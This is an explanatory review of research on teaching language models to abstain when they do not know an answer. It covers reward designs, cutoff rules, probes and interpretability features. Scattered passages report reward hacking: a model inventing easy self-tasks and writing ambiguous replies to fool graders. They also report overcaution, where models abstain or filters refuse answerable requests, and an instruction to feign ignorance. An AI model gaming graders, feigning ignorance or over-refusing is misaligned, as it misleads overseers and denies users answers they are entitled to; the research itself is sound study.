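| Model and reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two-valued | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL's reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

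A model trained to abstain can lose correct answers it could have learned to give. The two-valued row shows that the same Llama model could learn to answer 56.3% of the questions correctly, so it lost at least 21 correct answers per hundred questions under TruthRL's reward and at least 13 under KARL.

KARL produces more right answers than TruthRL's reward, but also more wrong ones. For Llama, it adds 7.8 points of right answers and 5.2 of wrong ones, which is a net gain if the penalty for an error is less than 1.5 times the credit for a right answer. For Qwen, it adds 14.4 points of right answers and 19.1 of wrong ones. If a right answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, Qwen scores 6.8 with TruthRL's reward and 2.1 with KARL. *KARL* ranks its own method first on both models, using a different measure that gives errors less weight when a model abstains often.

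The rule of one success in eight helps explain this leniency. Suppose a model answers the other seven times, each with probability p of being right. Abstaining earns +1 only if all seven answers are wrong, so it beats answering only when (1 − p)^7 is greater than p. This is true when p is below about 0.2, a much lower threshold than TruthRL's 0.5. A user who wants the model to decline whenever it is more likely wrong than right would find that it guesses too often.

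*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from TruthRL's reward and adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. An abstention gains 0.5 if one attempt in four succeeds and loses 0.5 if three in four do. The method makes this change after computing the advantages, because changing the reward itself would shift the group's average and weaken the signal for right answers on hard questions. It beat TruthRL's method on only 17 of the 31 question sets in AbstentionBench, and each result comes from a single training run.

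*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that search the web. It sets the reward for abstaining on each question according to the model's estimated ability, and lowers that reward when the model abstains too often in training.

### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

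2 × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is smallest on average when c equals the true chance of being right, so honest reports score best. Once training is over, the developer picks a threshold and replaces every answer below it with an abstention. A medical service could choose 0.9 and a quiz game 0.3 without retraining the model.

The term 2 × Y removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Without it, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 would earn 0.79 on average, but it could earn 1 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting a confidence of zero. With the term, trying to answer correctly earns 1.39 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer still earns 1.

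On the mixture that had silenced the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reward raised the share of questions the model answered after thresholding from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers used a small added layer to read the model's confidence from its internal activity. They did not test whether a model can learn to state its confidence in words, which a chatbot would have to do for users to see it.

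### Rewards without an answer key

Most questions people ask chatbots have no answer key. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two Qwen3 models on real requests from chatbot users and checked each reply against web pages. A reply earns 0 if the pages contradict anything in it and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" therefore earns as much as a right answer, which puts the answering threshold at 1. A model that abstained on every question would earn the maximum reward.

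When right answers and abstentions earn the same reward, the penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the model from abstaining on every question. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Equal rewards give equal factors, so training keeps the ratio of right answers to abstentions and removes mainly the errors. Suppose a model starts with 40% right answers, 50% wrong answers and 10% abstentions on a question. If the errors disappear, it ends with 80% right answers and 20% abstentions. On a question where it starts with 2% right answers, 88% wrong answers and 10% abstentions, removing the errors leaves 17% right answers and 83% abstentions.

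The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, came to abstain on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%. To check for over-abstention, Chen and colleagues told the model to guess whenever it was unsure. It got 20.6% right, compared with 18.0% when it was free to abstain. By that comparison, the model had withheld right answers to fewer than 3 questions in 100 by abstaining.

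This reward also works for long replies, which KARL's three categories don't suit. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. But when the penalty for drifting was too weak, the model earned its reward by writing short, uninformative replies.

Chen and colleagues also trained a copy of the model using a reward closer to an ordinary preference reward, in which a language model scored replies for overall quality. That copy made more false claims in long replies than the original model. In one example, correcting a factual error raised a reply's quality score by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10. The result agrees with evidence from InstructGPT and Leng and colleagues that a reward for general quality can fail to penalize invented details.

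*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) uses no outside evidence. The model invents tasks that it should or should not be able to do, then judges eight times whether it can do each one. Its reward is the share of those verdicts that match the majority. After 25 rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's score on SelfAware, a test of whether a model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, rose from 56 to 63 out of 100. But a model that is consistently wrong about its abilities still receives full reward, because the reward measures only agreement. The model also learned to invent tasks on which its verdicts would easily agree, until the researchers filtered those tasks out.

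Graders with an answer key can fail in a similar way. *KARL* reports that when a language model sorted replies into right, wrong and abstaining, the trained model began to write ambiguous replies that could pass as right if they contained the answer and as abstaining if they didn't. Checking replies for a fixed list of abstention phrases before grading them solved this problem. Human raters may also reward ambiguous replies, because a hedged guess can look both informative and modest.

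### From obscure facts to later events

These experiments mostly train models to abstain on old facts they never learned well. Wei and colleagues drew the documents for three of their four question sets from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the answers predate their models' training cutoffs. Their prompts stated when each question was asked, so a model could have learned to compare that date with its cutoff, but the published results don't show whether any did.

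Pan and colleagues come closest to testing whether reinforcement learning on general factual questions helps a model abstain on questions with outdated answers. They trained on 656 CRAG questions and tested on FreshQA, one of AbstentionBench's sets of outdated questions. For Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning recognised when to abstain better than any of the reinforcement learning methods, but for Llama-3.1-8B it came last. So there is no sign yet that reinforcement learning of this kind has a consistent advantage on outdated questions.

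GRPO may have difficulty teaching a model to abstain when its knowledge is outdated, because it compares the rewards of several replies to the same question. On an obscure question, a model tends to give different answers on different attempts and occasionally abstains, which training can reward. On a question about an office that has changed hands since the cutoff, it may give the same outdated name eight times. All eight replies then earn −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question that most needs an abstention. *KARL* found a related effect when it trained a model only on questions that the model already got right about 90% of the time. That model abstained on 0.5% of Natural Questions and answered 51% of them wrongly.

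A grader that checks replies against current web pages could at least detect that the name is outdated, which a reward model with the same knowledge cutoff as the chatbot could not. The developer would still have to get the chatbot to abstain on some of these questions before GRPO had any abstentions to reward. The largest model in these experiments has 70 billion parameters, and none of them trained a leading commercial chatbot, whose abstention rate at the start of training might be quite different.

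## How does a learned refusal differ from a rule?

Developers can write a rule for a chatbot, such as "decline any question about events after May 2026", instead of relying on rewards. They can put this rule in a filter outside the model, in a script of fixed replies, in the instructions the model reads before each conversation, or in a policy for scoring answers during training.

### Where developers put the rule

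An outside filter inspects a message before the model answers it. Anthropic uses such filters against misuse, and they redirect some messages on topics such as cybersecurity from Claude Fable 5 and its successors to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the filters "sometimes catch harmless requests". A filter for missing knowledge could similarly block every message that mentions a date after the cutoff.

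A scripted reply is a fixed sentence that certain words trigger. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, gives an example of what to avoid, in which a user asks about Tiananmen Square and the assistant replies, "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." The model has the information, although the reply sounds like an abstention. Goldberg considers a similar rule for missing knowledge, "never answer questions about people", and calls it "a very weak proxy" for abstaining when the answer is unknown. The rule would stop a model from answering questions about Columbus.

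The system prompt is a set of instructions from the developer that the model reads before the user's first message. In the version dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic tells Claude Opus 5 the current date and that its knowledge is reliable up to the end of May 2026. If a user asks who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, warn that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. If a user mentions a later event that Claude can't check, Claude "neither confirms nor denies" it. A chatbot that followed this rule would not have denied the capture of Maduro.

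A system prompt can also supply missing facts. The same prompt includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two models in June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Claude "knows about them only from this notice", so a few sentences, without any training, let it answer a question that was beyond its knowledge.

A written policy can guide the scoring of answers. OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking doesn't set how confident a model must be before it answers. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, an abstention could earn +0.9, which puts the threshold at 95% confidence, or −0.9, which puts it at 5%. OpenAI asks for more caution where an error could do serious harm, which would justify a higher threshold for drug doses than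 for film release dates.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested finished models against the Model Spec. For each of 596 prompts, they gave a grader model the whole Spec and a short note on what the prompt was testing. The grader scored each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. These figures cover the whole Spec, and only a small part of it concerns uncertainty.

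### What triggers the refusal

A filter or script responds to the wording of a question, whereas a learned refusal can respond to the model's internal activity. OpenAI gives the example of two questions, one asking for the MD5 hash (a code computed from a piece of text) of "hello" and the other for the hash of "gremlin". The first hash appears in many programming tutorials, so the model should give it. The model has probably not memorised the second, so it should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool. The questions differ by one word, and a filter could separate them only if someone had listed the hashes that the model has memorised.

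OpenAI's written guidance is that a model should express uncertainty when it is uncertain. This rule specifies how to reply, but the model still has to detect its own uncertainty.

The table shows how three mechanisms should handle three questions, for a model with a cutoff at the end of May 2026 and no web search. The entries follow from how each mechanism works and are not experimental results.

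| Question | Filter for later dates | Cutoff in the system prompt | Learned response to ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the men's football World Cup in July 2026? | Declines | Declines and suggests a search | Declines |
| What is the population of Paraguay? | Lets the model give an old figure | Gives an old figure with a warning | Gives an old figure, probably without a warning |
| Which countries will host the 2030 World Cup? | Declines, although the model knows | Answers, perhaps noting that plans can change | Answers |

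The system prompt works best on the undated question, where the model has no sign of ignorance that would trigger a learned refusal. The prompt gives the model its training cutoff and today's date, so it can work out that its figure may be old. OpenAI uses the same question in the Spec, where presenting a 2022 census figure as current is a violation.

The filter does worst on the scheduled event because it treats every late date as unknown. A learned refusal would make the same mistake if training had taught the model only to refuse questions that mention late dates.

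A filter with a 31 May cutoff allows questions about that day and blocks questions about 1 June, even though the training data may contain very little about either. The stated cutoff may also differ from the date when the model's knowledge actually ends. A learned refusal can become gradually more likely as the training data becomes sparser.

### Who can read and change the boundary

Anyone can read the cutoff rule in Anthropic's prompt. Willison (2026), a software blogger, welcomed the fact that Anthropic publishes old versions as well as current ones. Comparing the Opus 5 prompts of 30 October and 9 November 2026, for example, shows that Anthropic added Claude Fable 5.2 to the list of available models. Anthropic could correct a wrong cutoff just as easily, without retraining the model.

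A system prompt works only where the developer uses it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published versions apply to some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and updates to the prompts don't apply to the API, the service through which other companies build products on Claude. Those companies get the model's learned refusals, plus any rules they write themselves.

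The Model Spec is also public, but readers can't tell from it exactly where a model will abstain. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document partly a target and acknowledges that training can lag behind it or have unintended effects. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 18 August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but publishing the new text did not by itself change any trained model.

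Nobody can edit a learned boundary directly. To move it, developers have to train the model again or add a rule on top.

Filters and learned refusals also fail differently. A filter that wrongly blocks the question about the 2030 World Cup will block it for every user, but a developer can trace the mistake to one line and correct it. A model with a learned refusal may decline one wording of the question and answer another, and the developer has no single line to fix. However, a learned refusal may carry over to some cases that a filter's author didn't foresee, while the filter fails on all of them.

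Rules can also require false abstentions, in which the assistant refuses for safety reasons but claims not to know the answer. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant to "answer as if it did not know the information" when a straightforward answer would reveal protected information, such as whether a list of chemicals makes a weapon. In the example reply, the assistant begins by denying that it is aware of any such use. OpenAI expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use.

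### How well a stated date works

A cutoff date in a prompt has an effect only if the model applies it. In June 2026, Asai, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* by telling three models to answer as if their knowledge ended in an earlier year. For two of their question sets, they kept only questions that every model answered correctly without the instruction, so that a failure would mean the model had used knowledge it was supposed to ignore.

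Some questions were about events after the stated date, and others were only indirectly affected by such events. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2019 should predict that the Tokyo Olympics will open in 2020, but a model that uses its training data about the pandemic will not. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | Direct questions | Indirect questions | Indirect, with step-by-step reasoning | Indirect, with recall steps |
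|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.1% | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.7% | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their success on indirect questions, sharply for GPT-4o. Asai and colleagues suspect that the reasoning brought up relevant facts from after the stated cutoff date. They got better results with their own method, which has the model restate the cutoff in a sentence, recall relevant facts from before that date with their years, and then answer.

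The researchers also built a test from 900 historical events, 100 from each century from the 13th to the 21st. They kept only events whose year the model could give correctly, then asked whether each event had ever occurred. They varied the stated cutoff from the year of the event to nine years before it. With the plain instruction, Llama succeeded 67% of the time when the cutoff was the year of the event and 75% when it was nine years earlier. With both recall steps, it averaged 89.5%.

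The results show that a date in the prompt doesn't sort a model's facts into those before and after it. The model still has to work out when each fact became known and leave out the later ones. However, the models in this study had learned about the events they were supposed to ignore, whereas a model asked about an event after its real cutoff usually has no information about it. The study therefore doesn't establish that a correctly stated cutoff fails a third of the time.

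The historical test also differs from a test of abstention because it counts "No" as the right answer when the event comes after the stated cutoff. That answer is reasonable for a model playing someone in the past, but for a user in the present it is a false denial like the one about Maduro. A chatbot that followed Anthropic's instruction to neither confirm nor deny the event would fail the test.

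### How a rule can become a disposition

Written rules can also shape a model during training and then drop out of use. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did this at OpenAI for harmful requests. John Schulman was a co-author. Their policy sorted requests into categories and assigned each category a type of response, such as a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal or compliance. They turned the policy into rewards in four steps:

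1. They split it into yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticises the user.
2. A grader model estimated the probability φ that each statement was true of a given reply.
3. They added these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight w, to the score r from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The total reward was R = r + Σ wφ.
4. They chose the weights using sets of artificial replies that the policy ranked from best to worst. For each pair, the loss was max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)), which is zero only if the better reply leads by at least one point.

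Suppose the helpfulness model gives 1.2 points to a refusal that scolds the user and 1.0 to a polite one. The loss is 1.2. If the grader is certain which reply scolds, a weight of −1.2 on the statement "this reply scolds the user" lowers the scolding reply's score to 0 and removes the loss.

Mu and colleagues then trained chatbots with PPO and had researchers judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

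| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The F1 score, which combines the two percentages as 2ab/(a + b), was 97.1 with rules, 91.7 with human ratings and 95.8 with helpfulness training alone. The small gap between 97.1 and 95.8 could be due to chance. The benefit of the rules was clearer on unsafe requests from a public collection of chats, where they raised the share of safe replies from 69% to 96%, according to automatic grading.

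The human ratings had caused a worse problem in an earlier run. The model refused every harmless request in the test because too few comparisons ranked such refusals low. The experiment with invented researchers had a similar problem when its training set was unbalanced.

After training, the chatbot no longer needs the rules or the grader. Its refusals come from its parameters, and it was tested on prompts it had not seen in training. The refusal began as a rule but now works as a learned disposition. The drawback is that nobody can change it by editing a line of text.

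This method is harder to apply to abstention, because whether a model should abstain on a question depends on what that model knows. A policy on harm can usually assign a response from the request alone, so the same assignment works for every model. Written rules could still teach a model how to abstain, for instance by rewarding replies that suggest a search and penalising flat denials. To teach it when to abstain, developers have to check its answers, as *KARL* does. One statement in the 2024 study did concern whether a reply was complete and accurate, but a grader without outside evidence can judge accuracy only from its own knowledge.

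OpenAI later introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the text of a safety policy before answering. The company says such techniques help but are "not a complete solution". It lists respecting safety boundaries and expressing calibrated uncertainty as separate behaviours that often require different training techniques. It expects that explicit rules will never fully cover some skills, including communicating uncertainty well.

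### Can models predict their own refusals?

Even if training turns a rule into a disposition, a model might still be able to report which requests it will refuse. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, April 2026) tested this for safety refusals, using 300 base requests on ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm. Each request also had two paraphrases, which made 900 data points per model. A model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation, with no record of its prediction.

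| Model | All requests | Requests it usually but not always answered | Requests it usually but not always refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

All four models were worse at predicting their own refusals near the boundary between answering and refusing, where their behaviour varied. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy for Sonnet 4.5, whose predictions at the highest confidence level were right 98.3% of the time, but a poor one for GPT-5.2, which made 80% of its errors at that level. Llama predicted refusal too often, so it was right on 98.9% of the requests it almost always refused but only 68.7% of those it almost always answered.

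A model's ability to predict its own refusals doesn't show that it can predict which questions it will answer correctly. A request for a bomb recipe looks harmful whether or not the model has the recipe, so the model can predict its refusal from the request alone. To predict whether it can correctly identify who wrote an obscure dissertation, it needs some information about its own stored facts.

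Someone with no access to the model might also do well on the refusal test. Gondil reports that models refused 0.3% of requests at the middle level of harm and 57% at the next level up. Suppose they also answered everything at the two mildest levels and refused everything at the most severe. A person who predicted refusal only for the top two levels would be right about 93% of the time, as often as Sonnet 4. Gondil did not compare the models with an outside predictor, so the results can't show whether the models drew on knowledge of their own behaviour or a general sense of which requests chatbots refuse.

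## What shows that a model tracks what it knows?

Rewards can teach a model to abstain selectively only if it has some information about which facts it has stored. Researchers have looked for this information in the answers models give when asked how sure they are, and in the numbers a network computes while processing a question. Both kinds of evidence are correlations, in which some signal tends to be higher when the model is right. To show that the signal causes a model to answer or abstain, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the reply changes.

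### Asking a model whether it knows

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any RLHF. It used two measures, P(True) and P(IK).

P(True) is the probability a model gives to its answer being true. To measure it, the model answers a question, then reads the question again with its answer and chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False". When the largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. On short questions, the model judged an answer more accurately when the prompt also showed several other answers it had given. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for typical answers and was poorly calibrated.

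The models also had trouble rejecting all the listed answers. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

P(IK), short for "I know", is the chance that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it gives any answer. It required extra training:

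1. The model answered each question from the TriviaQA quiz collection 30 times, and a program checked the answers.
2. Each right answer became a training example that paired the question with "I know", and each wrong answer became one that paired it with "I don't know". A question with 20 right answers therefore had a target of two thirds.
3. The researchers added an output that gives a single probability at the end of the question, and trained the whole model to predict the labels.

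They scored the result with AUROC, the chance that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher score than one it usually can't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for the largest model.

| Type of question | P(IK) trained on trivia only | P(IK) trained on the first four types |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
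| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

P(IK) worked well on new trivia questions but carried over unevenly to other tasks. On story completion, the version trained only on trivia gave low scores to almost everything. A chatbot that abstained whenever this score was low would have refused to complete many stories it could have completed.

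The score also changed with information in the prompt, although training had used only bare questions. The largest model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. P(IK) rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. A chatbot could in principle use such a score to decide when to search the web and when it has found enough information.

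These results are all correlations, since the experiments did not test whether anything like P(IK) affects the models' replies. They also come mainly from models without preference training, although Kadavath and colleagues found that one fixed adjustment to the probabilities largely corrected an RLHF model's calibration.

A newer test shows that a model can have the facts and still answer wrongly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gave a Claude model questions about scientists, each with two candidate answers, then asked it separately about the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that fitted the right one. The model got both facts right for 76% of the questions but still chose wrongly on 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors. To predict them, a model would need to estimate both whether it has the facts and how well it will combine them.

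### Is the score about the model or the question?

P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for models in general, just as someone who had never used a particular model could guess that it will fail on obscure questions. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different pretraining text, and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right.

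| | Questions only A got right (650) | Questions only B got right (826) |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) from model A | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Average P(IK) from model B | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions it could answer itself. The questions' general difficulty can't explain that, because it would raise or lower both models' scores together. But the differences were only about 6 percentage points, so the scores contained little information specific to each model.

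Some tests of self-knowledge can't detect whether a model has information about its own knowledge. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) makes this criticism of SelfAware, the test that Kale and Dhami used. Its unanswerable questions include "What is a happy life?", which has no definite answer for anybody. The correct label doesn't depend on which model is answering, so a model can do well just by understanding the question.

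### Reading a model's activations

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. Researchers record the activations for many questions, label each question by whether the model answers it correctly, and train the probe to predict the label. In a linear probe, the prediction depends on a weighted sum of the activations. The scorer in kalomaze's experiment with invented researchers was this kind of classifier.

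Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, probed four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka asked the models to identify athletes, cities, writers and musicians, using 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones in each category. Before the models began to answer, probes separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. A measure that needs no training, based on how widely activity spreads across the neurons, reached 0.95 to 1.00.

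Brzezinka ruled out some simple explanations. The spread of activity separated famous names from real but obscure ones just as well, so it does not just detect made-up words. Classifying athletes by the number of tokens in their names gave an AUROC of at most 0.68. Randomly shuffled labels rarely gave more than 0.74, so the score is unlikely to come from luck in choosing the best of many layers with so few names.

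This signal could be read almost perfectly from the models' activations, but it had almost no effect on whether they abstained. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about the athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, and found two refusals and one hedged answer. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer and did not mention the option of declining, so a different prompt might have produced more abstentions.

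A probe may also pick up the style or subject of a question. To measure this, Seo and colleagues gave each question to a separate language model with 22.7 million parameters and no access to Llama 3 8B, the model under study. A classifier trained on the small model's output predicted, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 depending on the question set, which questions Llama would get right. The classifier could learn, for example, that Llama did better in some subjects than others, or that questions with two options are easier than open ones.

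On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, this question-only classifier scored 0.83 and a probe on Llama's own activations scored 0.89. When the training and test questions came from different subject areas, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.70, so much of the probe's original success came from the subject of the question. But the probe's lead roughly doubled, which suggests that Llama's activations hold some information about what Llama knows. The lead may overstate how much, because Llama can probably detect signs that a question is difficult that a tiny model misses.

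A much simpler signal did slightly better than the probe on the separated subjects. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its most likely first tokens, which gave an AUROC of 0.73. Part of what a probe detects may therefore already be in the model's ordinary output.

### Features for known and unknown names

A probe can find only what its labels describe. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into parts without any labels. It is a small separate network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations x from a few of them:

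x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features at any moment. Training minimises

‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ × (number of features in use)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

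Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this to Google's Gemma 2 models, using autoencoders trained on the base models. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. To find a feature for unknown names, they subtracted the share of known names that activated each feature from the share of unknown names that did. They scored each feature by its smallest difference across the four types and kept the one with the highest score. They found a feature for known names in the same way.

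The known-name feature responds to "LeBron James" and the film "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-name feature responds to the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the made-up song "Turquoise Submarine". In ordinary text, the activity of these features had almost no correlation with the token's probability, so neither simply measures how predictable the words are.

Up to this point the evidence is again correlational. To test for a cause, Ferrando and colleagues changed the features inside the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered questions. Turning up a feature means adding a multiple of its direction, αd, to the activations. They tried this on 100 questions about unknown names of each type:

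- With the unknown-name feature turned up, the model declined almost every question. It also declined to say where LeBron James was born.
- With the known-name feature turned up, it declined slightly less often. In one example, it gave a birth date for Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss.
- When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-name direction, it declined much less often.

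Turning up random features served as a comparison. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-name feature worked in both directions, but turning up the known-name feature did not reduce refusals. Even so, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that changing activations can suppress abstention as easily as induce it, so anyone able to edit a model's activations could stop it from abstaining.

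The unknown-name feature also affects recall. In the middle and later layers, parts of the network called attention heads copy facts about a person or film from the name to the place where the model writes its answer. Turning up the feature reduced the weight these heads gave to the name, even for known names. The feature may therefore make a model both more likely to decline and less able to retrieve the fact.

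### Does chat training reuse the signal?

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in base models, using autoencoders trained only on pretraining text, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. They infer that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, pretraining produces a signal for whether a name is familiar, and later training only has to connect that signal to the choice between answering and declining. This would help explain how rewards can teach a model to decline without a list of what it knows.

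The experiments show that the signal exists before chat training, but they don't establish that chat training connected it to refusals. The changes that produced near-universal refusal were about twice the size of the model's whole activation vector at that point, and changes that large may affect the reply through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of RLHF. Google included examples that encourage refusals in Gemma 2's training data, so supervised fine-tuning may have made the connection.

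Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same Gemma features with changes of natural size. They paired a question about a known name with a matching question about an unknown one, recorded the feature's value on each, and copied the value from the unknown question into the model while it processed the known one. They then calculated

sufficiency = (rise in abstention after copying) / (natural difference in abstention)

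Suppose a model abstains on 10% of known names and 60% of unknown ones. If copying the feature raises abstention on known names to 15%, it closes 5 points of the 50-point gap, so its sufficiency is 5/50, or 0.1. A sufficiency of 1 would mean the feature alone reproduces the whole gap.

Che and Li confirmed that turning the unknown-name feature up far beyond its usual range makes the model abstain. But copying in values from the usual range transferred only a small fraction of the difference. A similar test on a direction that controls refusals to follow instructions found an effect, so the method can detect such effects. The known-name feature also did little within its usual range. When a question used a person's rare alias, copying in the feature's value from their common name didn't make the model's answers as accurate as they were with the common name.

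The researchers then tried a broader signal, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing a known name's value with an unknown name's strongly increased abstention, but the opposite replacement did little to reduce it. This could happen if several parts of the network carry the same information, so that changing one leaves the others working. In Gemma, the pattern was reversed.

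Ferrando and colleagues did reduce refusals by removing the unknown-name direction, but they removed it from every layer and every token, whereas Che and Li changed one feature at the name itself. Both results fit a model that spreads information about familiarity over many features. Chat training may well reuse this information, but the single feature that Che and Li changed in their 2025 study accounts for little of the effect by itself.

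### Claude's "can't answer" circuit

A circuit is a set of connected features that together produce a behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a replacement model that approximates part of Claude's computation with 30 million interpretable features, mapped how these features influence each other on a given prompt, and tested the map by changing features in Claude itself.

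In one prompt, Claude was asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, whose name it doesn't recognise. Claude wrote that he plays pickleball when the prompt lacked the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant, continuing the text as a base model would. When the prompt included that formatting, Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features behind the apology. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group, so declining seems to be the default in a conversation. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the group, and Claude answered "Basketball".

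The researchers then changed the features to test this account. Turning up the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Claude name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Turning them down on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". These experiments show that the features affect a commercial chatbot's answers, and suggest that later training tied the "can't answer" response to the chat format.

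However, turning up the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make Claude decline. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' natural activity, a weakness that Che and Li examined in Gemma. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also chose successful examples to present, and say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

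### Familiarity is not knowledge

The same circuit may explain why Claude sometimes invents answers about well-known people. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers who traced the circuit. Claude had apparently recognised Karpathy's name without having learned which papers he wrote. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active on the Karpathy question and suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned down those known-name and known-answer features far enough, Claude declined.

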